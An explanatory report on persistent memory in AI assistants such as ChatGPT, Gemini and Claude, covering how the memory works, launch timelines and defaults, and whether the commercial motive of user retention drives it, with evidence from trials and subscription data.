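# The commercial incentives behind AI assistant memory and their effect on safety testing

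## What is assistant memory, and which companies offer it?

An AI assistant is a chat program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that runs on a large language model, a system that reads text and produces text in reply. Since 2024, the companies behind these assistants have been adding persistent memory, which stores information about a user for use in later conversations. Memory makes personalization possible by letting an assistant fit its answers to stored or inferred facts about one person. For example, someone who mentions a toddler in March may get birthday ideas for a small child in June without bringing up the child again.

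Memory is a selling point, and it also changes the product that safety testers have to examine. Two measures of its commercial effect are retention, the share of users or subscribers still active after a given time, and churn, the share who leave in a given period. A company can measure whether a feature changes either one with an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares what they do. Developers usually publish their safety findings in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. It is unclear whether the commercial value of memory leads companies to test it too little. A company with a reason to skimp on tests may still run them, and it may not publish every test it runs, so neither a commercial motive nor the absence of a published test proves that it tested too little.

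### How a fact gets from one chat to the next

A language model on its own carries nothing over between conversations. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a chat with a user doesn't change them. The model can use information about a user only if it is in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model processes before each reply. In a new chat, that window holds the user's first message and whatever the company's software adds. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude without memory a "stateless chat interface". Assistant memory is a store of text plus software that selects pieces of it and adds them to the window.

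Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a week of dinners and mentions that she doesn't eat meat. ChatGPT can use that fact for the rest of the chat because her sentence is still in the context window. To be available in later chats, the fact has to be stored, which can happen in several ways. She can ask directly, as in Search Engine Journal's example, "Remember that I'm vegetarian when you recommend recipes". The model can also write a short note unprompted, such as "User is vegetarian", and pass it to a storage tool. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found that tool in exported chat logs under the name "bio". In newer versions, a background process also goes through many old chats at once and writes a summary of the user that includes her diet among other details.

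Weeks later she opens a new chat and asks for packed-lunch ideas. The software may now search for relevant stored text, though according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it does this only when the extra context is likely to improve the response. If it finds the note, it adds it to the model's input along with her question; OpenAI tells users that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". The model then suggests meatless lunches because the fact is in its input, just as if she had typed it again. The note can also change a web search, so that a request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegetarian ones. Under the reply, a panel headed "Sources" may show which chat or saved note contributed, though OpenAI warns that the panel may leave out some of what shaped the answer.

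Sometimes the retrieved text is unwelcome or wrong. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* recounts how the developer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked for a picture of her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign because he had mentioned the place in an earlier chat. The Axios reporter asked for a portrait based on stored memories and got one with a wedding ring, though she was no longer married.

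A saved note is stored separately from the chat that produced it, so deleting the chat does not delete the note. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete both, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps for other copies. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may use old context in a limited way for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

Claude's memory has a similar overall design but different components. Until July 2026, it relied on a daily summary of past chats. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has read and updated separate entries, sorted by category, during conversations. Paying users can also ask Claude to search old chats. That search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

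So two people who type the same question may send the model quite different inputs. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A personalized configuration is the assistant with one user's memories, settings and connected data in place. It may be unique to one account, even though other people use the same model.

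### From saved notes to "dreaming"

In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its June 2026 upgrade, the company sorts the history of ChatGPT's memory into three generations.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory was a short list of saved memories, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024 and says it launched in April. Metz (2024), in *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now*, reported that the list had room for a couple thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. About 1,500 words take up 2,048 tokens. Joanne Jang, an OpenAI product lead, demonstrated the feature to Metz by writing in three separate chats that her daughter Lina would soon turn five, that Lina loved jellyfish and that Lina liked pink. In a fourth chat she asked only for a birthday card for her daughter, and got a pink one with jellyfish, Lina's name and her age.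 Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that this version was like a notebook. Its entries went out of date, so one about an upcoming trip to Singapore would still be on the list after the user had flown home.

On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on the user's whole chat history in addition to the saved list. It used the first version of a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which condenses many conversations into a picture of the user. Users could read and edit the saved list, but Search Engine Journal pointed out that they could only turn the chat history material on or off. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, noted that only paying accounts had the feature. Free users got a lighter version that June, which offered short-term continuity.

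The June 2026 release makes dreaming the main system. It rewrites entries over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a summary page, or go back to the old saved list. OpenAI reports gains on its own measures of memory quality. It also cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which it says made it possible to offer them the system. Paying users got twice the capacity. The rollout began with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and the cheaper plans due over the following weeks. It was still under way on June 12, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which contain no entry up to October 30 marking its completion.

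### Launches and default settings

Companies have differed on whether memory is on by default, a choice that affects everyone who never opens the settings menu. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains how to turn memory off but not how to turn it on, and the April 2025 update exempted people who had already opted out. Both imply that memory was on by default, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

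Google first let Gemini users save facts about themselves, such as a diet or an allergy, through "Saved info", which Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers* dates to late 2024. In mid-February 2025, two months before ChatGPT, Gemini became able to refer to past chats, The Decoder (2025) reported. Automatic learning from those chats followed in August, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* states that the setting is on by default. 9to5Google (2025) reported that free and paying users in selected countries got it first. Google was more cautious with data from outside the chat. Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos and other Google services, stays off until the user connects an app, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. MacRumors' *Google's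 Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) dates its free release in the United States to March 17.

Anthropic first made Claude's memory opt-in, but began turning it on by default within half a year. Its launch post of September 2025, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, called memory "fully optional" and told users to enable it in their settings. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* described how individual subscribers still had to turn it on that October. After free users got memory in March 2026, Syracuse University told its staff and students that both of Claude's memory settings were on by default. In August, Anthropic merged the memory of ordinary chats with that of Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported that the merged memory excluded health, politics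 and gender identity unless a user opted in. By November, memory was on by default for every individual plan. For business accounts, members of most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026 start with memory on, while members of older organizations each have to switch it on.

Less information is available about memory in Grok, xAI's chatbot. McGuinness, in *AI Memory Features for Personalization*, dates the feature to spring 2025 and says users can view and delete entries.

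| Company | Date | What users got | Plans | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb.–Sept. 2024 | Saved memories (test in February, all main plans by September) | Free and paid | On (implied) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | April 10, 2025 | Use of full chat history | Plus and Pro | On unless the user had opted out (implied) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | June 3, 2025 | Lighter use of recent chats | Free | On (implied) | OpenAI |
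| OpenAI | June 4, 2026 | Dreaming as the main system | Plus and Pro in the US; Free and Go to follow | Replaces the saved list unless the user switches back | OpenAI |
| Google | Late 2024 | Saved info | All free users from March 2025 | Empty until the user adds something | Android Central; McGuinness |
| Google | August 13, 2025 | Automatic learning from past chats | Free and paid, selected countries | On | Google; 9to5Google |
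| Google | January 14, 2026 | Personal Intelligence (Gmail, Photos and other services) | Free across the US from March 2026 | Off | Google; MacRumors |
| Anthropic | August 11, 2025 | Search of past chats on request | Max, Team, Enterprise | Runs when the user asks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Memory from chats | Team and Enterprise | Off | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | October 23, 2025 | Memory from chats | Max, then Pro | Off | Anthropic; BGR |
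| Anthropic | March 2, 2026 | Memory from chats | Free | On | Anthropic; Syracuse University |
| Anthropic | August 25, 2026 | One memory for chat and Cowork | Free, Pro, Max | On; sensitive topics off | The Next Web |
| xAI | Spring 2025 | Memory in Grok | Unclear | Unclear | McGuinness |

Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Facebook, also gained memory features in the first half of 2025. Memory has since spread to more parts of each product. By June 2026, Gemini Live, Google's voice mode, could also use past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

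### What ChatGPT writes down

Outsiders rarely see what these stores contain. Dash and colleagues gained access through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and those users requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them. The analysis covers 80 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers searched the histories for messages confirming a memory update, then traced each one to the note and the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants. In conversations with at least one update, about one user message in eleven led to a note.

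Their main finding is that the system created 96% of the entries without being asked. They searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. This search would have missed requests worded differently, and the trigger words the paper lists are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 96%, but it would take a great many missed requests to change the overall finding. The finding also fits poorly with OpenAI's later account of saved memories as notes that depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember.

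The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents of the entries. It marked 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR definition. This is the least certain of the figures, because the law counts any information relating to an identifiable person, which read literally would include nearly every note about a user, and because GPT-4o's labels matched those of the human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. About 7% of entries held data that the law gives extra protection, most often about health. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing health details unless a user asked. Seven percent of 2,050 entries is more than 140, and only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so if the labels are right, dozens of the protected entries were stored without a detected request.

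GPT-4o also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and its labels matched the human annotators' labels 93% of the time. The category is broad. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which the paper defines to include any preference or goal. Others were more intimate, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

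Most notes were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o compared each note with the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some notes fell into the last group because their facts came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One weakly supported note, "User likes Nirvana", was saved after the user asked for bands like Nirvana.

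The 80 volunteers were a small and unusual sample. They were heavy users, nearly three quarters were men, and almost all came from the United States or Europe. They were also willing to share their chat histories with strangers, which people with more sensitive histories may well have declined to do. The entries also come from the saved-notes system, before the 2026 version of dreaming, so the percentages may not apply to the running summary that ChatGPT now keeps.

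## Why do companies say they build memory?

ChatGPT created nearly all of the notes in Dash and colleagues' sample without an explicit request, so OpenAI evidently wanted memories to build up whether or not users asked for them. Its executives have said they build memory because it makes answers more useful, because people want it, and because it makes users less likely to leave. A company's main reason for building memory affects its incentives for safety testing. A company that wants better answers has its own motive to look for cases where memory makes them worse. If it mainly wants to keep users, it has less motive to look for faults that users don't notice or that they enjoy, such as flattery.

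### More useful answers

In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI justified memory almost entirely by its usefulness. In one demonstration, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for TTL, a system that sets a flash's brightness automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it has a record of the photographer's camera, waterproof housing and two flashes, so it recommends a specific trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will run both flashes automatically. In another demonstration, an outdated memory is worse than none. A user at home in California asks for takeout and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

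OpenAI's own tests also measure whether the model recalls and applies what it has stored, but not whether the user ends up better off. In some, the company gives the model a prompt that calls for a fact about the user, then scores whether the answer uses the fact correctly. Others cover preferences and the passage of time.

Gizmodo's *What's Cooler Than Building a Literal God?* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, also cited usefulness to consumers when she told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that memory was "number one" among the company's priorities for chat. Her example was a holiday search on Expedia, where ChatGPT would remember how the user had liked to travel before. Gizmodo's writer doubted that longer memory clearly leads to better results, and suggested that personalized chatbots foster unhealthy attachments that probably increase usage. The article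 gives no data for either point.

### What people want

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that "people want memory". According to CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025), he called enhanced memory his favorite feature of the year and said that people want features "that require us to be able to understand them". He also raised the privacy problem that ChatGPT's temporary memory was not encrypted, and he had no timeline for changing that.

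CNBC's story contains no survey or usage figure to support the claim about demand. The timing is also a reason for some caution, because GPT-5 had just come out to complaints that it was colder than its predecessor, and Altman was already describing a more personal GPT-6. Futurism treated his remarks as hype for the next model.

In December 2025 Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, that people like a chatbot "to get to know them and be warm to them" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *I Spoke With Sam Altman*). He called this a revealed preference, meaning one that shows in what people do, regardless of what they say. He said that some users who claim not to care about it still prefer it.

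That makes demand hard to separate from retention. If OpenAI judges what people want by what they do, its best evidence that they want memory is that they come back more often once they have it. A company that hoped only to keep its users would look for the same result. To tell them apart, OpenAI would also have to ask people whether they were glad to have the feature, or check whether it had helped them. Altman told the reporters in August that OpenAI was working with psychologists and tracking users' well-being over time, which could provide such a check, but the company had not made the data public.

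### Keeping users

OpenAI had set out its plans for a more personal assistant before any of these interviews. In late 2024 it wrote an internal plan, titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", to start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant". The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google later made a redacted copy public. BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* reproduces the central passage, which describes "one that knows you, understands what you care about" and can help with anything a capable person could do on a computer. Both that article and 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* quote a line saying the assistant would be "personalized to you and available anywhere you go".

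An assistant can hardly know someone across a website, a phone and an email account without storing something about them, though neither passage mentions memory by name. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, described the super assistant as aspirational for now when he testified in the Google case in April 2025, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025).

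OpenAI's plan put growth ahead of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that the company did not intend to make money from new features in the first half of 2025. It wanted enough usage to test new sources of revenue in the second half. It also planned two "moats", or defenses against competitors, to raise daily use and make ChatGPT clearly the better assistant. It listed search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people" among its long-run competitors, so it was aiming for a large share of people's time.

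Khaleej Times' *OpenAI’s vision for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "Growth and revenue won't line up forever." The newspaper connects this with the cost of serving a growing number of users. OpenAI could mean that this cost would exceed its income, or that it would eventually have to choose between gaining users and charging them, but the quote is too short to tell which.

BGR calls the document "heavily redacted". OpenAI's methods for building the two moats are missing, so outsiders cannot tell whether memory was one of those methods. The redactions also hide what the company thought it would have to watch as it reached "less engaged users". Guessing at the missing details is risky, since The Decoder guesses that an unnamed competitor in the document is xAI's Grok, while Khaleej Times thinks the description points to Meta. The readable parts establish that OpenAI wanted an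 assistant that knows its users and that it wanted more daily use, but not that it wanted the assistant to know its users in order to increase daily use.

Altman came closer to making that connection in December 2025, when OpenAI was in what it called a "Code Red" prompted by Google's Gemini 3 model (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*). Kantrowitz asked him what would matter most if AI models became interchangeable. Altman answered that distribution and brand would matter, and that in ChatGPT "personalization is extremely sticky". He said people love that the model gets to know them over time, and that OpenAI would push on that much more. He compared the loyalty that follows a good experience with a model to the way most people supposedly pick a toothpaste once and buy it forever.

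Kantrowitz went further in his article about the interview. He called memory OpenAI's "real moat", wrote that the switching cost of leaving ChatGPT could become extremely high, and concluded that the company "could have a lock in". Altman did say "moat" in the same answer, but about ChatGPT's new browser and business customers. People may stay with an assistant because it serves them better than its rivals do, or because leaving would mean teaching another assistant everything again. Only the second is lock-in, and Altman did not say which he had in mind. Two months earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he had predicted that most people would want one AI service that still knew them inside other companies' apps. He also said he would bet against a winner-take-all consumer market, which suggests that he did not expect memory to tie everyone to ChatGPT.

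Turley treats retention as a measure of usefulness. Asked on a March 2026 podcast to divide 100 points among all possible metrics, he gave all 100 to long-term retention, because people coming back after three months is "the sign of durable value". Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of the episode, names search and personalization as the two biggest product investments behind ChatGPT's retention, though this is a paraphrase, not a quotation. It also lists personalization among OpenAI's priorities during the Code Red, when the company paused work on advertising, health agents and shopping. Turley's reasoning is sound for most products, since people drop tools that don't help them, but it fails when people stay because starting again elsewhere is too much trouble.

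The bluntest statement comes from an April 2026 memo to OpenAI staff, in which chief revenue officer Denise Dresser argued that deeper integration into a business customer's systems raises switching costs, and that customers who adopt several OpenAI products make the company "harder to replace". The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* reports that one of those products, built for Amazon's cloud, provides memory and context across interactions. Dresser was writing about firms with long contracts and about integration in general, of which memory is one part. Her memo is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders value switching costs, but weaker evidence that they designed ChatGPT's memory to create switching costs for individual users.

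All of these people work for OpenAI, which particularly needs loyal users because of its market position. In its 2025 strategy, OpenAI complained of "powerful incumbents" that use their distribution to favor their own products, and argued that phone and computer owners should be free to choose their default assistant. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use Android and Gmail, so it may need memory less to keep users and be more interested in using the data it already has. Meta and Microsoft also have large existing products to build on, so OpenAI's reasons are weak evidence of theirs.

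### Anthropic's free memory

Anthropic gave memory to Claude's free users on March 2, 2026, during a rush of new sign-ups. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported "unprecedented demand" over the previous few days and interpreted the move as an attempt to keep the new users. ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan, and Anthropic was also making it easier for people to copy and paste their history over from ChatGPT.

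Paying customers had been able to use Claude's memory since the previous autumn, so Anthropic only had to decide when to extend it to free users. It may have fixed the date before the rush began. Still, it was an expensive time to give free users more computing power. In her memo the following month, Dresser claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity and that its customers were getting slower, less reliable service as a result. She was attacking a competitor, but if she was even partly right, Anthropic was giving free users capacity it was short of.

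A company may want to match a rival's memory feature even if it doesn't believe that memory locks users in. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is used to an assistant that remembers, and may go back if Claude starts every chat from nothing. Adding memory removes that reason to leave. It also gives new users better answers, so the timing suggests that competition was a motive but doesn't rule out usefulness as another.

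### What memory costs to run

Memory uses computing power both when software writes notes or a summary and when the retrieved text lengthens the model's input. Across hundreds of millions of users, small amounts per person become a large total. OpenAI says a roughly fivefold reduction in computing power made dreaming practical for free users. The same computing budget would now cover about five times as many of them, though the company did not say how much computing power dreaming used before or after the reduction.

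Turley describes computing chips as a zero-sum resource at OpenAI, because a chip that serves ChatGPT can't be used to train new models or run Codex, the company's coding tool. Offering memory for free therefore takes chips from other work, and OpenAI presumably expects a return in loyalty, later subscriptions or advertising, though it may not have calculated that return in advance. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Turley thinks that judging everything by revenue per chip would have ruled out Deep Research, a research tool that became popular.

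### Comparing the reasons with what companies did

Each reason leads to somewhat different expectations about how a company would set up memory.

| Choice | If the aim is better answers | If the aim is to meet demand | If the aim is to keep users | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On, if memory helps most people | Off could be enough, since those who want it can turn it on | On, so that memories start to build up early | ChatGPT and Gemini use past chats by default; Claude began with memory off and later turned it on; Gemini's access to Gmail and Photos is off |
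| Export | Easy, so that another tool can use the same facts | Easy, if users ask for it | Easy to bring memories in, hard to take them out | Anthropic helps people bring in history from rivals |
| Deletion | Easy, so that users can remove errors | Easy, if users ask for it | Possible, but laborious | Users can delete memories, but removing one fact from ChatGPT can take several steps |
| Plans | Everyone, as cost allows | Whoever asks for it | Free users included, since they can leave without canceling anything | OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave new versions to paying users first |

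Anthropic turned memory on by default, which suggests that user demand isn't the whole explanation. If companies were only answering requests, Anthropic could have left memory off and let interested people turn it on. But the default also helps people who would like memory and never open the settings menu, so usefulness explains it as well as retention does. Google kept Gmail and Photos disconnected, and Anthropic left health and politics out of its merged memory unless a user opts in. Demand, usefulness and retention don't explain these decisions well, because both companies gave up information that could have improved answers and strengthened users' attachment. Privacy law or fear of a scandal may explain them better.

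The order in which plans received memory is just as ambiguous. A company might give a feature to subscribers first to sell subscriptions, or because the feature costs too much to give away. OpenAI's account of its fivefold saving supports the second explanation for dreaming. The later extension to free users may have been generosity that OpenAI could now afford, or an investment in keeping people who might otherwise switch to Gemini.

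ChatGPT's saved notes remain when a user deletes the chats they came from. This may suggest that OpenAI built memory to retain users, but it also helps them, because someone can clear out old conversations without having to explain her diet again. The summary page that OpenAI added in 2026 doesn't settle the question of motive either. It lets users correct mistakes, which improves answers, but it also gives them a reason to put work into a profile that they would be sorry to lose.

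Whether a company supports export is clearer evidence of its motives, because a memory file that works well in a rival product helps users but also makes it easier for them to leave. Anthropic's import tool is weak evidence of principle, since a company trying to win users from ChatGPT benefits when they can bring their histories. Stronger evidence would be a market leader making memories as easy to export as to import. If an A/B test found that one version of memory gave better answers and another brought more people back, the company's choice of which to release would also be better evidence of its priorities than an interview.

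## Does memory keep users from leaving?

OpenAI's executives believe that personalization makes people stay, but outsiders can't tell whether memory raises retention, or by how much. To measure the effect, a company would need a long A/B test. It could give a random share of new users, perhaps one in a hundred, an assistant that has no memory but is otherwise identical. After six months or a year, it would compare what share of each group was still active. The test should use new users, because taking memory away from people who are used to it would partly measure how much they resent losing a feature.

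No AI company appears to have published a test of whether memory keeps users from leaving. Some have probably run one, since a company that releases features in stages can easily withhold memory from a comparison group.

Even a good test comparing users with and without memory would not show why people stayed. It would help to add a third group who have memory and can move it to a competitor with one click. If these users stayed as long as the ordinary memory users, memory would be keeping people because they like what it does. If more of them left, part of the effect would be lock-in.

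People with many stored memories would rarely cancel even if memory had no effect on cancellations, because memories accumulate the longer someone stays. Suppose ChatGPT saves five memories a month about every user and nobody cares about them. Someone who quits after two months leaves with 10, and someone who stays a year has 60. Counting everyone's memories at the end of the first month would remove this problem, but people who chat more generate more memories and are also the most likely to keep using the product. Comparing users who turned memory off with users who left it on has the same weakness, since the first group may include more people who distrust the company or use ChatGPT only occasionally.

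### Trials with and without memory

The best public substitute is a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026). People asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of the earlier sessions, regenerated every night. The survey chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, life events and hobbies. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only the survey chatbot could use it. The analysis covers 992 people and 4,960 conversations.

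Participants in both personalized groups rated their chatbot as knowing them much better than the control group did, but this had little effect on how they felt about it. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot grew over the five days in all three groups and ended almost identical, averaging 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose from day to day, but no faster with memory than without it.

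Drop-out didn't differ reliably between the three groups either. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, a loss of just under 10%. If the groups were about equal at the start, each had around 370 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of up to four percentage points between two of them. Reducing drop-out by four percentage points in a week would be very valuable to a company, so the trial rules out little beyond a huge effect. The researchers had also planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in people's ratings, but finished with about 330.

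The study found weak evidence that people tell a chatbot more when it remembers. Participants in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose faster over the five days. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The counts were also one of many exploratory analyses outside the preregistered plan. If the effect is real, more disclosure gives the software more to remember, which would make the stored profile more valuable to the user and to the company.

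Other exploratory results were mixed. The memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a task about unusual uses for a household object, but after the study they were less inclined than the control group to agree that people should seek advice or care from chatbots. They also reported less willingness to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, before it had anything to remember. The researchers suspect this early gap came from extra instructions they had given the personalized chatbots on how to tailor their answers. The two groups' chatbots therefore differed in more than memory.

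The study also lasted only five days. By the last session, the memory chatbot had four earlier conversations to draw on, all about relationships. ChatGPT may have hundreds from a longtime user, on subjects as different as tax and knitting.

An earlier, longer trial got a similar result. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. For half of those who started, the chatbot was given summaries of their earlier conversations and instructed to use them. Memory made no difference to how likable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or to how many dropped out. But people whose chatbot had memory placed it about three points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend".

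The study focused on warmth, which the researchers adjusted by altering the model's internal activity. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with warmer versions rated it 13 points higher on personalization. Memory may have added so little partly because a friendly manner already gave people some of the feeling of being known. This also makes a company's internal figures harder to interpret, because if an update both improves memory and makes the assistant friendlier, either change could explain a rise in retention.

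### Why paid volunteers are poor stand-ins for customers

Neither trial could have detected much of an effect on leaving, because the researchers paid people to stay. Google DeepMind's participants earned $20 an hour, or nearly $9 for an average session, plus $4 for finishing all five sessions. They would lose money by quitting a chatbot they found dull, unlike ChatGPT subscribers, who save money by canceling. Participants also had no competitor to switch to. Drop-out therefore mainly measures how many people got sick, got busy or forgot to log in.

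A smaller experiment shows that drop-out can be a poor predictor of voluntary use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot and a control group played word games. In each group, 65 people completed the follow-up survey, but only 14 of the chatbot users had carried on after the study ended, compared with 40 of the word-game players. The experiment didn't test memory, but it suggests that equal drop-out with and without memory is weak evidence that customers would be indifferent to it.

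A better academic trial would pay people for answering surveys, let them use any assistant they liked, and see which one they were using months later.

### Wanting memory and noticing it

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support chatbot for 14 days. Participants felt that its help was more personal when it remembered their experiences, and they were frustrated when it lost corrections they had already made. They found the guided conversations more helpful over time but didn't reliably use the chatbot more often. People may find an assistant more helpful without using it more often, and a company's usage figures would not show that benefit.

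*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-management chatbots over four weeks with 60 adults. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, and one also had access to sleep, heart rate and other data from a smart ring. About 44% of the people with the ring praised the chatbot's personalization, compared with 14% of the others. People weren't assigned to the groups at random. They had answered different flyers, one of which advertised the ring, so some of the enthusiasm may have been for the ring itself.

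Not all users want their assistant to remember more. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants noticed that their chatbots forgot some conversations. One stressed that everything should be preserved, while six wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that it wouldn't come up again. Another idea was to block certain memories temporarily and restore them later. An assistant that only accumulates memories could give users who want this kind of control a reason to leave.

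All three studies involved emotional support, where being known by the assistant probably matters more than it does when fixing a spreadsheet. The studies show that people talk about memory and care about it, but none included a group whose assistant had no memory, so they don't show what people would do without it.

People ask for memory in interviews but rate chatbots the same without it in trials. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. For four months, 40 people wrote to "Luke", an AI diary companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each session used one of seven memory setups, chosen at random, which ranged from a plain summary of past conversations to the full history. The model's accuracy on direct questions about past conversations ranged from about 20% to 70% across the setups, but users' satisfaction barely changed.

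The researchers then looked for moments that involved memory, such as a user asking "Do you remember?" or the companion bringing up an old topic. These occurred in only about 3.5% of sessions. When a user referred to something from the past and Luke's reply showed that it remembered, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher than when it didn't. This is a correlation based on just 48 sessions, but it suggests that memory can matter a good deal in rare moments even if the effect doesn't show up in an average over all chats.

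Luke also often failed to use the facts it had. With the full history in its context window, the model showed that it remembered in only 22% of the moments when users referred to the past. When one user mentioned planning to relax with the music Luke had recommended, Luke replied with a generic wish that it would bring some calm, although the same model could name the artists when asked directly. A better model might use the history more often, so these results could understate the effect of memory in current products. Every version of Luke had at least a summary, so the study doesn't show how people would have reacted to a companion with no memory.

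### What subscription records show

Unlike the trials, payment records cover people spending their own money, but they lack the trials' random assignment. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses email receipts from a panel of Americans to check whether people who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025, were still paying for it on June 30, 2026. Among the 40,857 who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, 80.4% were still subscribers, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who paid for both.

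Most dual subscribers who cut back to one service kept Claude. About 25% of all dual subscribers ended up with only Claude and 5% with only ChatGPT, while roughly two thirds still paid for both.

By then ChatGPT had been drawing on subscribers' full chat histories for more than a year, yet about a fifth of the ordinary subscribers and more than a quarter of the dual ones still left. Even more might have left without memory, but the figures can't show whether that is true because YipitData has no information on who used memory or how much ChatGPT had stored about them. People who pay for two assistants are also probably comparing them, so they might have been quicker to drop ChatGPT regardless of memory.

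YipitData's retention rates are probably too high. For subscriptions bought directly from the AI company, it counted a person as active for up to 400 days after signing up unless it saw a cancellation, and it acknowledges that it may miss some ChatGPT cancellations. Its panel leans slightly toward men and the upper middle class. YipitData sells this kind of data, so it benefits from publishing striking comparisons, though it says the figures don't show that Claude caused anyone to leave ChatGPT.

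The large group of users who kept both services can switch without starting over with an empty memory. Someone in this group can let Claude build up a memory of her over a few months, then stop using ChatGPT when Claude's memory is good enough. In the meantime she pays for two subscriptions, or for none if the free plans suffice.

### The cost of starting again

If memory does keep users from leaving, economists would expect it to work by raising the switching cost. Suppose a user would get $2 a month more value from a rival assistant than from her current one, and she expects to use it for 12 months. Switching would gain her $24. But her current assistant has stored details about her job, her allergies, her half-finished novel and how she likes her emails written, and she would lose $40 worth of that context by switching. She stays, even though she thinks the rival is better. If an import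 tool carried over most of the context and cut her loss to $10, she would switch.

| | Without an import tool | With an import tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the better rival over 12 months | $24 | $24 |
| Value of the context she loses | $40 | $10 |
| Net result of switching | –$16 | +$14 |
| What she does | Stays | Leaves |
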